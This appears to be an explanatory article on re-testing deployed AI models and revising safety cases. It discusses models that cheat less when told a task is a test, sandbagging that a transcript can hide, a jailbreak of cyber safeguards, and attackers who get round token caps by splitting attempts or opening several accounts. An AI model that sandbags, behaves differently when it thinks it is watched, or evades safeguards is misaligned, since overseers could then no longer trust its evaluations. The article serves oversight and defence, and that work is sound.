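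In a smaller experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. Still, a change in cheating that large could alter a capability score even if the model's ability stayed the same, so a team should keep the wording of its tasks identical when it compares scaffolds.

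Repeating a test on unchanged weights doesn't make the model more likely to suspect it is being tested, because it has no memory of the last round. If both scaffolds contain the same clues, much of the effect of suspicion on the scores should also cancel out when the team compares them. But a new scaffold might let the model search the web for a description of the test or read notes from an earlier run. The team should remove such notes and look for signs of suspicion under both scaffolds. It can also vary the stated purpose of some tasks to see whether the score changes.

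Transcripts alone can't rule out sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. AISI found that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. A model with this ability might sandbag without leaving any sign of it in the transcript.

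A stronger check is to fine-tune the model to do well on some dangerous tasks and then test it on others. If the model was holding back on both sets, training on the first should also stop it holding back on the second. Redwood Research notes that this can fail if the model sandbags only on the tasks in the final test, or if the trainers can't recognise its best work. When Goemans and colleagues wrote the 2024 template, they thought frontier models were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. Models now often consider whether they are being tested, so a developer shouldn't rely on that judgement. UK AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging in December 2025, and a re-test could include several of them.

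### Choosing a response

If the model scores above the threshold, the developer can no longer rely on the safety case's inability argument. To keep the model in service, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent people from using the dangerous ability. The 2024 template calls this a control argument, and it requires evidence that the safeguards work.

Tighter filters are often the quickest safeguard to add, and they don't affect most customers. But a developer that tightens a filter after a re-test has to test the new filter too, and should give outside testers time to attack it. Before the release of GPT-5.5, AISI's specialists took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked across OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

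Vetted access suits abilities with important legitimate uses, such as finding software flaws. The developer can keep the ability available to hospitals or security companies after checking who they are, though someone may still steal or resell their access. Restricting a model after release is harder than releasing it to a small group first, because customers may already have built products on it.

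A developer can limit a model's tools by turning off its own web search or code execution, but an outsider's scaffold can still supply tools from the customer's computer. Limits on run-time budget can also be worked around. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens. On the trend, a cap of 10 million tokens would lower that to about 17.5% per attempt, but the attacker could make five capped attempts with the same 50 million tokens. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.825⁵ ≈ 62%, about twice the chance from one long attempt. The real figure would be lower, because attempts on the same target often fail for the same reason. The cap would still have to cover each customer's total use, and an attacker could get round that by opening several accounts.

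If these measures aren't enough, the developer can withdraw the model. That protects against further misuse of a hosted model, but harmless users also lose access, and attackers may switch to a competitor's model. A temporary restriction is a useful intermediate step. The developer could limit long cybersecurity runs to vetted customers during the re-test, then lift the limit if the result is reassuring.

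### Revision and emergency protocols

Under Goemans and colleagues' 2024 template, developers write two procedures in advance. The revision protocol, a policy document attached to the safety case, explains how the developer will update the case when circumstances change. The emergency protocol explains how the developer will promptly take the system offline if evidence shows that the case is failing. The template doesn't specify who makes these decisions or how quickly. A usable version would name someone with the authority to restrict the model at any hour, set a deadline for each step and include practice shutdowns.

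The template places both protocols under its claim about novel attacks. But a new scaffold may instead help people carry out familiar attacks, which the template covers in a separate branch based on pre-release tests. Developers should therefore apply the protocols to both branches. Otherwise they could have no plan for what to do when those test results no longer hold.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make the broader criticism that work on AI has concentrated on the decision to release, whereas engineers in industries such as aviation maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system. They also object that the template supports its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. The developer can show that it has monitoring and two protocols without explaining why these would prevent harm. That explanation would have to compare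 how quickly an attacker could cause harm with how quickly the developer could notice, decide and act.

### Why the response may come late or not at all

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm may occur before developers can detect it and respond. How serious this problem is depends on how fast the attack moves. Operations in the 2025 espionage campaign could last for days, which gave Anthropic time to ban accounts while it was still investigating. A self-spreading program might do most of its damage in hours, before anyone could begin a re-test, so the developer needs safeguards against such fast attacks in place beforehand.

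Early restrictions can help with slower attacks, but several people still have to do their jobs well. The 2024 paper suggests giving each claim in a safety case a probability and combining the probabilities. Suppose monitoring detects a dangerous technique in time in 80% of cases, the re-test confirms the danger in 90% of those, and the company acts promptly in 70% of the confirmed cases. All three steps succeed in only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 50% of cases, although each seems fairly reliable. In this example, making the company more willing to act would help more than improving the test.

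The template's other stated weakness is that developers may lack that willingness, because they have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a product. Suppose a three-week withdrawal would cost a company $60 million in sales, and leaving the model alone carries a 1% chance of $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so withdrawal is worthwhile for society if customers' own losses are moderate. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, its expected cost is $20 million, and keeping the model on sale saves it money. A filter that halves the risk for $3 million would cut the company's expected cost by $10 million, so the company has a reason to choose the filter even when withdrawal would be better for everyone else.

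Greater liability would narrow that gap, as would a regulator with the power to order a withdrawal. Another remedy is recurrent authorisation, which the Institute for Security and Technology recommends in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A developer would regularly need fresh approval to keep a model in use, and permission would lapse without a new assessment. The Institute recommends this because a short review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview failed to reveal the model's most concerning behaviour, which appeared only during monitored use afterwards. Recurrent authorisation would work badly if the authority approved every renewal automatically or lacked the staff to examine the evidence.

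None of these remedies can recall published weights. The developer of an open-weight model can stop hosting it, ask websites to remove it and warn defenders, but people will keep their copies. The 2024 template therefore calls for more foresight before such a release. Afterwards, much of the remaining protection must come from outside the model. Goemans and colleagues (2026) give the example of DNA synthesis companies screening orders for dangerous sequences, which could stop an attacker whichever model they had used.

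### Documented cases

There are very few public examples of a developer going through the whole process. No developer appears to have published a case where it re-tested an unchanged model because of an outsider's new technique and then restricted the model.

The clearest published re-test involved a changed model. In AISI's first evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network, in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month after the model's launch, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, chance could easily explain that difference. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. An outside institute can therefore repeat a demanding test within weeks, although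 AISI did so here because of new weights rather than a new scaffold.

None of the known restrictions on released models is a full example of re-testing a model and acting on the result, either. Anthropic reported no new capability test after the 2025 espionage campaign, and neither it nor OpenAI reported one for released models after the cryptography discoveries. Developers may have re-tested older models privately, and some may have replaced a model before a re-test seemed worthwhile. Without a published case, outsiders can't tell how long a developer takes to restrict a model after a new technique appears, or whether it would give up a lot of revenue to do so.
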